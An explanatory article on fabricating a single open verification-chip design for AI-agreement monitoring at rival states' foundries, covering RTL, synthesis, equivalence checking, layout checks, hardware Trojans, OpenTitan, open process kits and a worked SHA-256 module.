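# Fabricating One Verification Chip Design at Rival States' Foundries and Proving the Versions Equivalent

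## The arrangement, and how a design becomes a chip

A verification chip is an integrated circuit that produces evidence an outside party can check about what a computer system is doing. Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence depend on such chips. The chip would sit in or beside a monitored data centre and do a narrow job, such as computing hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the traffic, signing records with a secret key, or blocking data that the agreement forbids. Rival governments do not trust each other's factories, so one idea is that they publish a single design and each government fabricates it at a foundry (chip factory) under its own control. Mathematical proofs and physical inspection would then be used to check that each government's chip matches the published design. Engineers already use most of these checks in ordinary chipmaking, but using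 them between states that expect each other to cheat is still a proposal.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a gateway that sits on the wires between an AI cluster and the outside world, hashes the traffic, and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, the party that wants assurance. The gateway must prevent the Prover, which runs the cluster, from hiding much information in the traffic, because the Prover could otherwise run undeclared work and smuggle out the results. It must also prevent the Verifier from extracting the Prover's proprietary information through the device. If the Prover made the gateway's chip, the chip might report hashes of data that never passed, while a chip made by the Verifier might leak the Prover's data along with the hashes.

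Cankaya and colleagues think it is hard to establish mutual trust in a single piece of hardware. They cite a survey of chip-verification methods by Ilhan and colleagues (April 2026), who concluded that no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary. They arrange their gateway so that the two sides never have to trust the same processor. The other option is to try to establish that trust by combining techniques, starting from a design that everyone can read.

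### One published design, two foundries

The best-known proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor that has access to all data going in and out. The whole design was to be open source, so that outsiders could audit it, and robust to tampering by states. The report also described a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, which leaves open who would fabricate the processor in a real deployment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) kept the openness requirement and renamed the secure processor a guarantee processor. Both reports require the supply chain for the enclosures and processors to satisfy "all relevant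 parties".

That last condition matters because an auditor can read an open design without learning whether a particular chip follows it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists designing and verifying a secure processor among the likely key difficulties for FlexHEGs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest using open-source device designs that are as simple as possible and the same across parties, along with physically scanning the finished devices and overseeing their manufacture.

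*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what international trust would require. States could adapt an existing open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which are roots of trust (small security blocks that vouch for the rest of a system). Suspicious states might object that a design they did not write could hide a subtle weakness; Aarne and Petrie mention the speculation that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. States could then write a new design together and justify each choice to one another. If they still did not trust the design, every signal could pass through two chips that implement the same specification, one designed and manufactured by each bloc, and the device would lock down whenever their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie estimate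 that this would raise overhead from something like 5% to 10%. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs.

Dual fabrication of one design combines features of the last two options. In Aarne and Petrie's redundant pair, each bloc designs its own chip, so a mistake by one team probably does not recur in the other's work. With a common design, the two chips can match at every clock tick, and both sides can write proofs against the same text. However, any flaw in that text appears in both chips, so comparing their outputs will never expose it. The flaw also cannot be patched afterwards. *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to find bugs in roots of trust, reports that flaws at this level persist in every deployed device.

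### From text to silicon

The common text, called the reference design, is a single register-transfer level (RTL) description that all parties have agreed on and published. It lists the chip's registers, which each hold a value between clock ticks, and gives the logic that computes each register's next value. Engineers write it in a language such as Verilog.

One example is the register `locked` in a device that compares two chips. It must go to 1 at the first mismatch and stay there until a reset. The signals `a` and `b` are one output bit from each chip, and `valid` is 1 when there is something to compare.

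```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  locked <= ~reset & (locked | (valid & (a ^ b)));
```

At each clock tick, `locked` becomes 1 if `reset` is off and either `locked` was already 1 or a valid comparison found `a` and `b` different. This description doesn't specify any transistors or a foundry.

A synthesis program turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of standard cells and the wires between them. A standard cell is a small pre-drawn circuit, such as a NAND gate or a flip-flop (which stores one bit). The cells usually come with the foundry's process kit, a set of files that also includes its drawing rules and models of how transistors behave. *LIB-TRAP* (2026), a study of malicious changes to standard cells, describes outside foundries as supplying both the kit and the cell libraries to their customers. A few kits are open to anyone, but most are confidential.

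Suppose State A's library has an exclusive-or cell, a combined AND-OR cell, and an AND cell with one inverted input. Synthesis can build the circuit from those three and a flip-flop. State B's library, to exaggerate the difference, has only two-input NANDs and NORs, inverters and flip-flops. The exclusive-or alone now takes four NANDs, and the whole circuit takes nine cells. The two netlists look very different, but the next value of `locked` depends on only five bits (`reset`, `valid`, `a`, `b` and the present value of `locked`), so a person could write out all 32 cases and confirm that the netlists agree in every one. Equivalence checking proves mathematically that two descriptions of a circuit give the same outputs for every input, even when there are far too many cases to list.

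Another program then arranges the cells in rows and draws the wires between them on stacked metal layers. The result is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually stored as a GDSII file. Because each state draws for its own foundry, its layout is party-specific. A layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) extracts the circuit from the layout and compares it with the netlist.

The foundry turns each layer of the drawing into one or more masks, the stencils through which light patterns the silicon. The mask shapes don't match the drawing exactly, because the foundry adjusts them in advance to make up for optical blur. Wafers then go through many rounds of exposure, etching, implanting of dopants (atoms that set how the silicon conducts) and metal deposition, before the foundry or a contractor cuts them into chips and packages them. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible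 Inversions* (2026), a design firm that hands its files to a foundry depends on the files being transferred safely, nobody tampering with the masks and wafers, and the process following the layout exactly.

The same RTL gives different layouts at two foundries because the foundries' cell libraries differ, as in the example, and so do their minimum widths and spacings, cell heights and numbers of metal layers. Transistor speeds differ too, and where a signal would arrive late, the tools use stronger cells or add buffers. Even repeating the job at one foundry may not reproduce the layout. Baker and colleagues warn that the programs may be nondeterministic and take a lot of computing to re-run, since a modern design job can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. An inspector who compares photographs of State A's chip and State B's chip will learn almost nothing, because the chips have the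 same function but different geometry. The inspector has to work back from each chip to its own layout, then to its netlist, and finally to the reference design.

### Relying on one's own chip, or on the other state's

How much of that work a state needs depends on whose chip it relies on.

Suppose the device holds both chips and each state trusts only its own. Cankaya and colleagues use this pattern for random numbers: each party brings its own generator and commits to its values before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither party has to trust the other's hardware. Each state needs to know that the reference design is sound and that its own foundry built it properly, but it doesn't need to open the rival's chip. Equivalence checking and LVS still help catch tool errors and sabotage by insiders, and the state can run them privately, on its own files, with its own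 staff. The rival's chip could still disagree on purpose to force a shutdown or try to send data out covertly, so the state has to control the wiring around it.

One state may have to rely on a chip that the other made, either because the device has room for only one processor, as in the basic FlexHEG design, or because one chip holds the signing key. Countries without a suitable foundry must rely on other states' chips from the start, though Aarne and Petrie argue that they could still trust a redundant pair, provided they trust the two blocs not to collude. The state that fabricated a given chip is its making state, and the state that wants assurance about it is the inspecting state. The inspecting state must repeat every check in the chain itself instead of accepting the making state's results. This includes re-running the proof that the netlist matches the reference design. For the finished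 chip, Baker and colleagues name two further tasks: showing that the silicon matches the claimed layout, and showing that the layout corresponds to the claimed netlist with no analog additions. The usual way to check the silicon is to strip the chip layer by layer and photograph each layer, mostly with a scanning electron microscope (SEM).

Opening a chip to inspect it destroys it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that nobody knows a way to prove two chips identical, so opening dozens of them gives no guarantee about the ones in service. The inspecting state gets only a probability of catching a compromised device. In Aarne and Petrie's worked example, inspectors sample one device in a thousand and an attacker slips in 1,000 compromised devices. The chance that at least one lands in the sample is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about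 63%. With a single compromised device, the chance is 0.1%, and Harack and colleagues conclude that inspecting finished chips cannot protect a system that one modified chip can break. That seems a strong reason to put both chips in the device wherever they fit.

Choosing an older manufacturing process makes the problem somewhat easier. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify finished leading-edge chips, which have tens of billions of transistors under dozens of layers, without destroying them. But a device that monitors an AI chip from outside does not need leading-edge performance, and they suggest that states could cooperatively produce such devices at older fabrication plants.

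### A state that controls its own foundry

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate hidden change to a chip's circuit. *LIB-TRAP* describes Trojans by their trigger (the condition that activates them) and their payload (the effect). In the circuit above, a Trojan might hold `locked` at 0 whenever a secret 64-bit pattern has just arrived. The pattern's arrival is the trigger, and the missing alarm is the payload.

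*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* lists who might insert a hardware Trojan: an untrusted foundry, a rogue process engineer, or someone who intercepts the files in transit. Under dual fabrication, the adversary is a state that controls its own foundry and can fill all of these roles at once. It can alter a library cell, a mask or a dopant implant, and it can falsify the production records. It can also make an unaltered batch for inspection and an altered one for use. Keeping inspection methods secret would not help much. Aarne and Petrie observe that the main attackers are the participating states themselves, who will know how the oversight works.

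Some ordinary safeguards are weaker against a government. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that many people in a company would by default know about a change to a chip's masks, because of approval requirements, paper trails and several layers of sign-off. That is a serious obstacle for a lone saboteur. A government can order the approvals and produce the paperwork, though it still runs the risk that one of those people talks.

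The adversary cannot secretly edit a reference design that everyone has a copy of, interfere with the rival's foundry, or fake a proof that the rival recomputes with software it trusts. But it may have helped write the reference design. Baker and colleagues point out that when the designer is untrusted, the design must be searched for backdoors as well as matched to the hardware.

Each step in making and installing a chip leaves a different question open. A state can settle the questions about masks and silicon for its own chip inside its own foundry, but a state inspecting another's chip needs evidence that the state that made it could not have arranged.

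| Step | Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference design (RTL) | Does the text do what the parties agreed, with no backdoor? | Joint review, simulation, proofs of particular properties |
| Netlist | Does the list of cells compute the same function as the RTL? | Equivalence checking, re-run by the inspecting state |
| Party-specific layout | Does the drawing contain the netlist's circuit and nothing else? | LVS, and a search of the drawing for additions |
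| Masks | Do the masks carry the agreed layout? | Oversight at the foundry and production records, both weak against the making state |
| Finished silicon | Does the chip match its layout? | Layer-by-layer SEM imaging of a random sample |
| Installed chip | Does the chip in service resemble the ones that inspectors opened? | Random selection, custody records, comparison with the other state's chip in operation |

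## Writing one design that several foundries can build

Most of a digital chip moves easily from one foundry to another. As with the circuit for `locked`, a synthesis program can rearrange the logic to suit the gates and flip-flops in each foundry's library. Designers make this easier by keeping anything that depends on a particular cell or an exact delay out of the RTL. For example, mixignal's *User Guides*, a set of design notes, advises against placing clock buffers by hand and against mixing registers that act on the clock's rising edge with registers that act on its falling edge.

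A complete chip also has parts that no synthesis program can produce from RTL. These include dense memories, random-number sources, oscillators, fuses that hold keys, the pads that connect to the outside, the circuit that resets the chip at power-on, and sensors that detect attacks. Engineers have to redraw each one for every process. Rival states also have no common text to prove such a block against, which leaves a gap in the evidence. The easiest answer is usually to leave the block out and use a substitute, though every substitute has drawbacks.

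### Substitutes for the parts that belong to one process

Large on-chip memories usually come as macros, which a foundry's own software generates to the designer's specifications. A designer can use ordinary registers instead, but they take more area. A bit in a macro memory typically takes six transistors, while a flip-flop takes around twenty or more. Earl Grey, the stand-alone chip design of the OpenTitan project, has 128 KiB of main memory, or about a million bits, according to OpenTitan's datasheet. Registers are therefore practical for a small chip with one fixed job but not for one that runs general software. Earl Grey also keeps its program in a megabyte of flash, which holds its contents without power. Registers lose their contents when the power is off, so a portable chip has to build its function into the logic or load its program through the pins at every start.

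An external clock can replace the on-chip oscillators, which also makes the two states' chips easier to compare. Earl Grey's clocks run at the wrong frequency until the boot code loads calibration values, then stay within 3% of their target, according to OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification*. Two chips at opposite ends of that range would be a full tick apart after about 17 ticks. Driving both chips from one clock wire prevents this drift, but whoever controls the wire can send a pulse too short for signals to reach the registers in time, making the chip compute a wrong result. The oscillator should therefore be somewhere both states can inspect it.

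A reset pin can likewise replace the power-on circuit. In the comparison device, whoever controls that pin can clear `locked` and erase the record of a mismatch, so the device should either log every reset or require both states to approve each one. The chip can also take its core voltage from the circuit board instead of an internal regulator, so each state can supply the voltage its own transistors need.

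The foundry or a specialist supplier has to draw the pads for each process, including each pad's driver, its conversion between the chip's internal voltage and the external one, and its protection against static electricity. All the designers can do is keep the pads few, slow and simple. According to OpenTitan's chip specification, some pad properties, such as how strongly and how quickly a pad drives its wire, are not available on every platform.

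Keys are harder to handle because chips usually hold them in fuses, a small memory that the maker can write only once. Without fuses, someone has to load the key into registers after fabrication, and again after every loss of power unless a battery keeps the registers powered. Whoever loads a key may also know it, so each state could load its own key into its own chip, and a record would count only if it carried both signatures. The two chips' signatures would then always differ, so the device would have to compare the hashes before the chips sign them.

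Attack sensors protect a chip from people who can touch it. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how a German laboratory fired lasers and electromagnetic pulses at OpenTitan chips to cause faults, and looked for ways to extract keys through side channels (physical traces of a computation, such as its power use). A chip without sensors has to rely on its enclosure and the second chip for protection. A fault in one chip will show up as a mismatch unless the attacker causes the same fault in both. The second chip does nothing against side channels, but these only matter if the chip holds a secret.

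### Randomness from a coin flip

A random-number source is the hardest block to verify by testing. *On Entropy and Bit Patterns of Ring Oscillator Jitter* (Saarinen, 2021) analyses a common kind, the ring oscillator, which is a loop of inverters that switches continuously, with slight variations in timing caused by heat. American and German standards require makers to justify their estimate of how unpredictable the output is. The inverters are ordinary cells, but the timing variations depend on the manufacturing process, so each foundry's version needs its own measurements. Even good measurements are not enough between rivals, because a Trojan could replace the noise with the output of a cipher whose key is known to the state that made the chip, and the numbers would still pass every statistical test.

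Cankaya and colleagues get around this by combining numbers from both parties' generators. Their gateway overwrites fields in network packets that a sender could use to smuggle out information, such as the number at which a connection starts counting its data. Predictable replacements would make connections easy to hijack, so the values must be random. But if one party chose them, that party could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues therefore use a commit-and-reveal coin flip. With a hash as the commitment, it would run like this:

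1. Each party's generator picks a random 256-bit value.
2. Each party sends the other a hash of its own name followed by its value.
3. When both hashes have arrived, each party reveals its value, and the other recomputes the hash to check it.
4. The device combines the two values by exclusive-or, bit by bit.

If the Prover's value is 1011 and the Verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. The result is uniformly random as long as one value is uniformly random and the other doesn't depend on it. The hashes keep the values independent, because without them the party that revealed last could choose its value to get the result it wanted. The names stop a party from copying its rival's hash, waiting for the rival's value and revealing the same one, which would force the result to zero.

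The party that reveals last can still cheat, because it learns the result first and can refuse to go on, blaming a fault. If the rules then allow a new flip, a party that wants a particular bit to be 1 gets it three times in four, because it succeeds half the time on the first flip and half of the remaining times on the second. The agreement could treat every refusal as an incident, which would expose repeated cheating but not prevent an individual biased result.

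In the gateway, the parties prepare random values in bulk and use them in strict order, so the protocol doesn't slow the traffic. Both can check that the gateway wrote the right value into each field, using passive splitters on the optical fibre. Because both parties know every number, a coin flip can't produce a secret key. A chip without its own source of random numbers also loses some defences. The OpenTitan design, for instance, uses fresh random numbers to scramble its on-chip memory.

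### How OpenTitan isolates the foundry's parts

OpenTitan shows how much of a commercial security chip can be open. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that Chromebooks now contain OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip, made by the Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton. Google presents the open design as a way to have several suppliers or to keep complete control of manufacturing.

The designers put wrappers around low-level parts that a foundry's customer may want to swap. OpenTitan's *lowRISC Hardware Primitives* calls these parts primitives and defines each by a fixed name and set of ports. The rest of the RTL refers to a primitive only by name. Each swappable primitive has a generic version in plain RTL, used for simulation and as the functional reference. A company building the chip copies the generic version into its own technology library and rewrites the implementation without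 changing the name or ports. It can keep that library out of the public repository, which matters when the code contains a foundry's confidential material.

A list of mappings then sets which version FuseSoC, the build program, uses for each name. For Xilinx's FPGAs (chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture), the list maps the AND gate to a Xilinx version and the clock divider to the generic one, because the Xilinx library has no divider. If nothing settles the choice, FuseSoC picks a version and prints a warning that the selection was non-deterministic. OpenTitan's guide tells users to treat that warning as an error. Two states would have to publish their mappings along with the RTL, since the same RTL with different mappings can produce a different chip.

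For a simple digital part, an equivalence check can prove that the foundry's version matches the generic one. This does not work for an analogue block, because its generic version is only a stand-in for simulation. A wrapper shows where the uncheckable part begins, and a reader can trace every wire into or out of it but cannot inspect what is inside.

In Earl Grey, most of the analogue parts are in one block, the Analog Sensor Top, and Nuvoton controls most of its protective features. The memories and fuses are separate foundry parts. *OpenTitan*, a page by lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains the project, states that the entropy source (which supplies random bits), sensor block, memories and power circuits are proprietary to silicon vendors and foundries, and typically commercial or closed-source. Almost every function of the chip combines open and proprietary parts.

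| Function | Open, portable logic | Closed or foundry-specific part |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Health tests and conditioning of the raw bits | Physical noise source |
| Keys | Fuse controller with access locks and integrity checks | Fuse memory |
| Program and data | Memory controllers | Flash and SRAM macros |
| Clocks and resets | Logic that divides and distributes them | Oscillators, regulators and power detectors |
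| Attack detection | Logic that responds to alerts | Sensors |
| Pins | Logic that connects functions to pins | Pads |

Even the open part of a production chip can differ from the published text. OpenSecura's *OTP Controller Technical Specification*, which describes OpenTitan's fuse controller, lists several random constants that each chipmaker must replace before fabrication, including the keys that scramble secrets stored in the fuses. Under dual fabrication, an inspecting state can't run an equivalence check against constants it hasn't seen. If both states know the constants, the scrambling no longer protects either state's secrets from the other, so a common design should probably drop the scrambling.

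OpenTitan has not yet been tested in the way that dual fabrication would test it. The other production user that lowRISC names is Rivos, which chose Darjeeling, a version of OpenTitan for use inside larger chips, so the two companies did not build the same design. lowRISC also sells engineering services to adapt OpenTitan to other processes and foundries, which suggests that porting it takes much more than rerunning synthesis.

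### A SHA-256 module as the example

A much smaller design can avoid nearly all of these parts. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns a message into a 256-bit hash, and a module that computes it would be useful in almost any verification chip. The module is also small enough to follow through every check from RTL to silicon.

The function works through the message in blocks of 512 bits and keeps a running hash of eight 32-bit words. For each block, it copies the running hash into eight working words, `a` to `h`, and mixes them in 64 rounds. Round `t` uses a fixed constant `K[t]` and a word `W[t]` that comes from the block:

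```
T1 = h + S1(e) + Ch(e,f,g) + K[t] + W[t]
T2 = S0(a) + Maj(a,b,c)
new a = T1 + T2        new e = d + T1
new b, c, d = a, b, c  new f, g, h = e, f, g
```

The additions drop any carry beyond 32 bits. `S0` and `S1` each combine three rotated copies of a word by exclusive-or. `Ch` uses each bit of `e` to choose between the matching bits of `f` and `g`, and `Maj` takes the majority of three bits. After the last round, the module adds the working words to the running hash.

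The first 16 values of `W` are the block itself, and the module calculates the other 48, where `s0` and `s1` are two more mixing functions of the same sort:

```
W[t] = s1(W[t-2]) + W[t-7] + s0(W[t-15]) + W[t-16]
```

Each new word in the message schedule depends only on the previous 16, so the module can hold 16 words at a time and drop the oldest after each round.

The message arrives on one pin, one bit per clock tick, and shifts straight into the message-schedule registers. The sender adds the padding that the standard requires and holds a `load` pin high while a block arrives. The module then computes one round per tick, so a block takes 577 ticks in total, with 512 for loading, 64 for the rounds and one for the final addition.

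The module needs 1,030 registers: 256 for the working words, 256 for the running hash, 512 for the message schedule and 6 for a counter that runs from 0 to 63. A finished version would add a few for control. Because its input is serial, the module would hash only about 89 million bits per second at 100 MHz, while Cankaya and colleagues plan for links that carry 100 billion. A real gateway would need wider inputs and many copies of the module working in parallel.

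Beyond portable logic, the module needs a power supply and six signal pads: clock, reset, data in, `load`, a `read` pin for requesting the result, and data out. It needs no memory macro, because the message schedule fits in registers and the 64 constants become ordinary gates. It holds no secret, so it needs no fuses or random source. If the chip also had to sign the hash, it would need a way to load and protect a key.

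### What the specification must fix

Two chips can both compute SHA-256 correctly and still show different values at their pins on a given clock tick. To make them comparable, the reference specification has to fix details that an ordinary design team might leave open.

Reset is one of them. In OpenTitan, a reset takes effect when its wire goes low, without waiting for the clock, whereas the `locked` circuit resets on the next tick after its wire goes high. Either works, but two chips that follow different conventions may start on different ticks.

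The specification also has to give every register a reset value, which is not always zero. SHA-256 starts its running hash from eight constants, the first of which is 6a09e667 in hexadecimal. Designers often leave data registers without a reset because the chip overwrites them before using them, and the message schedule could work that way. But a register without a reset powers up holding 0 or 1 by chance, and if that value ever reaches a pin, the chips can disagree even though nobody has cheated. A cheating state could then dismiss real mismatches as false alarms. Resetting all 1,030 registers takes some extra chip area, which seems worthwhile here.

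Undefined values can also make the foundries' versions differ. Verilog has a value X, which, as the conference paper *I'm still in love with my X* explains, can mean unknown, uninitialised or "don't care". Real silicon has no X, so when the RTL assigns X to a signal, the synthesis program may choose 0 or 1, whichever makes the circuit smaller. Two programs may choose differently, and both netlists then match the RTL but differ from each other. Suppose the SHA-256 module tracks its three phases (loading, hashing and reading out) in a two-bit register. The register's fourth value has no meaning, and a designer might assign X in that case. fpgacpu.ca's *Verilog Coding Standard* forbids assigning X and asks for a default that covers every remaining case. For this module, the default could send the chip back to its reset state.

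Chipmakers often link a chip's registers into a chain so that a test machine can shift their contents in and out. OpenTitan lets each chipmaker replace the files that assign pins for this testing. Two verification chips should have the same test mode on the same pins, or none, since a test mode on only one chip would add behaviour that the reference design does not describe.

Finally, the specification has to fix the timing at the pins. It must name the clock edge on which the chip reads its inputs, the tick on which the first bit of the hash appears, and what the output pin carries at all other times, most simply 0. It also needs limits in nanoseconds. Suppose the clock runs at 10 MHz, so a tick lasts 100 nanoseconds, and State A's chip settles its output after 8 nanoseconds while State B's takes 20. A comparator that samples 80 nanoseconds into the tick will read both correctly. A chip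 could still send information by varying its delay within the permitted range. Cankaya and colleagues face the same problem with the hashes that leave their gateway. They pass the hashes through a separate stage, controlled by the Prover, that sends them on with new timing. The Verifier watches that stage's output to check that the Prover has not altered the hashes.

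## Building the design in each foundry's process kit

Once the states agree on a reference design, each must turn it into a layout that its own foundry can make. The foundry's process kit contains drawing rules, transistor models and standard cells, and usually also pads, memories, and rule files for checking a layout automatically.

Each standard cell comes as a set of files. Castañeda, Recchioni and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Standard-Cell Library for IHP 130 nm Developed by Students*, describe a course at ETH Zurich in which students made their own cells. Every cell needed five kinds of file:

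- Verilog, for the cell's logical function
- LIB, for its delays and power use under different conditions
- LEF, for its outline and the places where wires can connect
- SPICE or CDL, for its transistors and the connections between them
- GDSII, for its full geometry

These files can be inconsistent. If the Verilog file describes an AND gate and the GDSII file contains the layout of a slightly different circuit, an equivalence check will still pass because it uses only the logical function.

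### The open kits

Foundries traditionally give their kits only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. *Open-source PDKs and EDA tooling recommendations* (Multanen, Karkee and colleagues, 2026) dates the first exception to 2020, when Google and the American foundry SkyWater published the kit for SkyWater's 130 nm process. GlobalFoundries followed with GF180MCU, the German research institute IHP with SG13G2, and the Chinese foundry ICsprout with a 55 nm kit in October 2025. All four kits carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and republish the files.

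| | SKY130 | GF180MCU | SG13G2 | ICsprout 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest transistor feature | 150 nm | 280 nm | 130 nm | 55 nm |
| Standard cells | Over 400 in the main library | 229 in each of two libraries | 84, or 220 in the ETH library | Included, but without GDSII files at release |
| Memory macros | Many sizes, from a generator | Four, from 64 to 512 bytes | Included | None at release |
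| Fabrication | ChipFoundry shuttles | wafer.space shuttles | IHP's own scheduled runs | Small test runs |

The GF180MCU counts come from VLSIDA's *GlobalFoundries 180 nm MCU Open-Source PDK (gf180mcu)*, a tutorial that compares the kit with SKY130. The process names are a loose guide to transistor size. GF180MCU's standard cells work at up to 5 V, and *Democratizing Silicon* (Benini, Gürkaynak and Wallentowitz, 2026) describes the process as a high-voltage technology with 500 nm transistors.

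Most open designs reach a foundry on a shuttle, a production run in which many customers share one set of masks. Tiny Tapeout (2026), a service that puts many small designs on one chip, sent its May batch of SKY130 designs to a ChipFoundry shuttle. The GF180MCU route is newer. FOSSi Foundation (2026), a non-profit for open chip design, announced wafer.space's first shuttle in February, and Tiny Tapeout's *wafer.space GF180* later reported a working chip and prices from $4,000 for 1,000 dies. ETH Zurich has received two fabricated chips, and both passed their first tests. One used the instructors' starter cells, and the other used a later library that included cells by students.

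The ICsprout kit is the least mature. ICsprout released it as a preview that had not passed full silicon testing and barred its use for commercial mass production. According to ECOS Team's *ICsprout 55nm Open Source PDK Officially Released!* (2025), the release left out the cells' GDSII files. A designer can still place and wire the cells from their LEF outlines, but the foundry has to insert the transistors' geometry, so the designer never holds the complete layout. An American and a Chinese foundry could already build the same design, using SKY130 and ICsprout's kit respectively, if it needs no memory macros.

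### What changes under a confidential kit

A state that wants a smaller or better-tested process will probably have to use a confidential kit, which makes the design hard to share. Benini and colleagues ran into this with a clock generator that they ported to processes at 65, 22, 12 and 7 nm. Other groups have often asked for a copy, but the design contains technology data under confidentiality agreements, so sharing it requires the foundry's permission. The cell supplier and the maker of the design software may also have to agree. Getting permission takes six months on average, and the team has to start again for each new recipient.

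In theory, a designer can share a version of the design that only names the cells, and the recipient can fill them in from its own copy of the kit. For dual fabrication, that version would show the inspecting state how the cells connect but not what is inside them, which is a serious obstacle to inspection.

Confidential process kits also narrow the choice of tools. OpenROAD, the main open program for physical design, lists support for only a few confidential processes, including GlobalFoundries' 55 nm and TSMC's 65 nm. For others, someone has to write the settings or buy commercial tools. But a commercial kit usually offers more cells and a memory generator, and has been used in production for years.

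### From RTL to layout

Most open chip projects use Yosys for synthesis and OpenROAD for the later steps. LibreLane, which the FOSSi Foundation hosts, runs both in sequence from one configuration file. The FOSSi Foundation's *A powerful and versatile ASIC infrastructure library* lists ready-made settings for SKY130, GF180MCU and SG13G2.

The programs also read a constraints file, which sets the clock period and timing margins. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025) compared open and commercial tools on the SG13G2 kit by giving both the same RTL and constraints, including a 50 MHz clock. Two states should likewise publish one constraints file, so that both chips must meet the same limits at their pins. They should also name the exact release of each kit, because the files change. In *Basilisk* (2024), for example, Sauter, Benz and colleagues altered some of IHP's cells to make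 them easier to wire.

**Synthesis.** Yosys turns the Verilog into generic gates and registers. It then passes the logic between the registers to a program called ABC, which simplifies it and picks cells from the foundry's library. The quality of this step can matter as much as the choice of foundry. *Insights from Basilisk* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes improvements to the open flow for a large processor chip on IHP's process, which raised the predicted clock speed from 33 to 77 MHz and shrank the logic by almost 40%. Much of the gain came from better ABC scripts and from fixing Yosys, which had not been giving ABC the settings it needed to use the library's delays, so ABC had treated every gate as equally slow. Two states that use different versions of the tools can therefore get very different netlists even from the same kit.

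**Cell mapping.** ABC can build any logic from a few kinds of gate, but flip-flops are harder to replace. In the SHA-256 module, 16 of the 32 bits in the running hash's first reset value, 6a09e667, are ones. If the design uses flip-flops with a built-in reset and a library has only the kind that resets to 0, synthesis can store those 16 bits inverted and put an inverter on each side of the register. The chip's outputs don't change, but the equivalence check has to allow for registers that hold the inverse of their counterparts in the reference design. If Yosys finds no substitute for a missing cell, it leaves a generic cell in the netlist and the later steps fail, so the problem shows up before fabrication.

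A small library also makes a design larger and slower. Castañeda and colleagues laid out an 8×8 matrix multiplier with their library when it had 39 cells and again when it had 220. The area fell from 1.36 to 0.92 mm² and the shortest clock period from 6.05 to 5.05 ns, although the instructors had also improved the cells in the meantime. IHP's own library gave 1.42 mm² and 4.89 ns. The course team attributes most of the saving in area to the ETH cells' smaller transistors.

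**Floorplan.** The designer fixes the chip's size and the positions of its pads, memories and power wires. GF180MCU comes in variants with three, four or five wiring layers. Memory macros block most of the wiring layers above them. Sauter and colleagues rearranged their caches to use 24 macros instead of 36, which left more room for wires. The SHA-256 module has no macros, so it avoids this problem.

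The logic supply voltages also differ, with SG13G2 at 1.2 V, SKY130 at 1.8 V and GF180MCU at 3.3 or 5 V. The circuit board can supply each chip separately, but the signal pins must share one level. Multanen and colleagues give 3.5 V as the highest gate voltage on IHP's process, so 5 V signals from a GF180MCU chip could damage an IHP chip on the same board. A common level of 3.3 V would suit both.

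**Placement.** OpenROAD arranges the cells in rows and tries to keep the wires between them short. The rows are 3.78 µm high with IHP's cells and 3.92 or 5.04 µm high with GlobalFoundries'. If the cells sit too close together, the wires won't fit. Sauter and colleagues had most trouble with dense, irregular blocks such as the boot ROM, a table of start-up code that synthesis turns into gates. OpenROAD's default settings did not spread these blocks out, so the team had to tune the settings. The 64 constants in the SHA-256 module form a similar but small table of 2,048 bits.

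**Clock tree.** The RTL treats the clock as one signal that reaches every register at the same instant. In the layout, OpenROAD builds a tree of buffers to carry the clock to all 1,030 registers of the SHA-256 module, and small differences in arrival time remain. These can cause a hold violation, in which a new value reaches a register before it has finished storing the old one.

Suppose one register's output changes 0.4 ns after its clock edge and passes through a selector that takes 0.2 ns. The next register's input must stay unchanged for 0.1 ns after its own clock edge, which arrives 0.6 ns later than the first register's. The old value must therefore stay until 0.7 ns, but the new one arrives at 0.6 ns. The usual repair is to add a delay buffer on that path.

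Slowing the clock doesn't fix a hold violation, because the same clock edge releases the new data and captures the old. The message schedule is especially prone to these violations, since its bits move from register to register with very little logic in between. Each foundry's cells have different delays, so the same path may need a buffer in one layout and none in the other. An uncorrected violation can make a chip compute wrong hashes at every clock speed, or only when it is cold, so two chips could give different hashes even if neither was tampered with.

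**Routing.** OpenROAD plans the wires roughly and then draws them exactly. When Sauter and colleagues reran the earlier version of their flow, hundreds of violations of the drawing rules remained after routing. They eliminated these violations by using narrower but more numerous power wires, adjusting the placement, and moving more wires to the upper layers. Routing also takes the most computing. In tests by Multanen and colleagues, one processor core needed up to 55 GB of memory, and a problem late in routing meant running the whole flow again.

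Foundries also limit how much charge a wire can collect during manufacture, because too much can ruin the transistor it connects to. Routing programs stay within the limit by moving wires to other layers or adding small diodes, so one state's chip may contain diodes that the other's doesn't.

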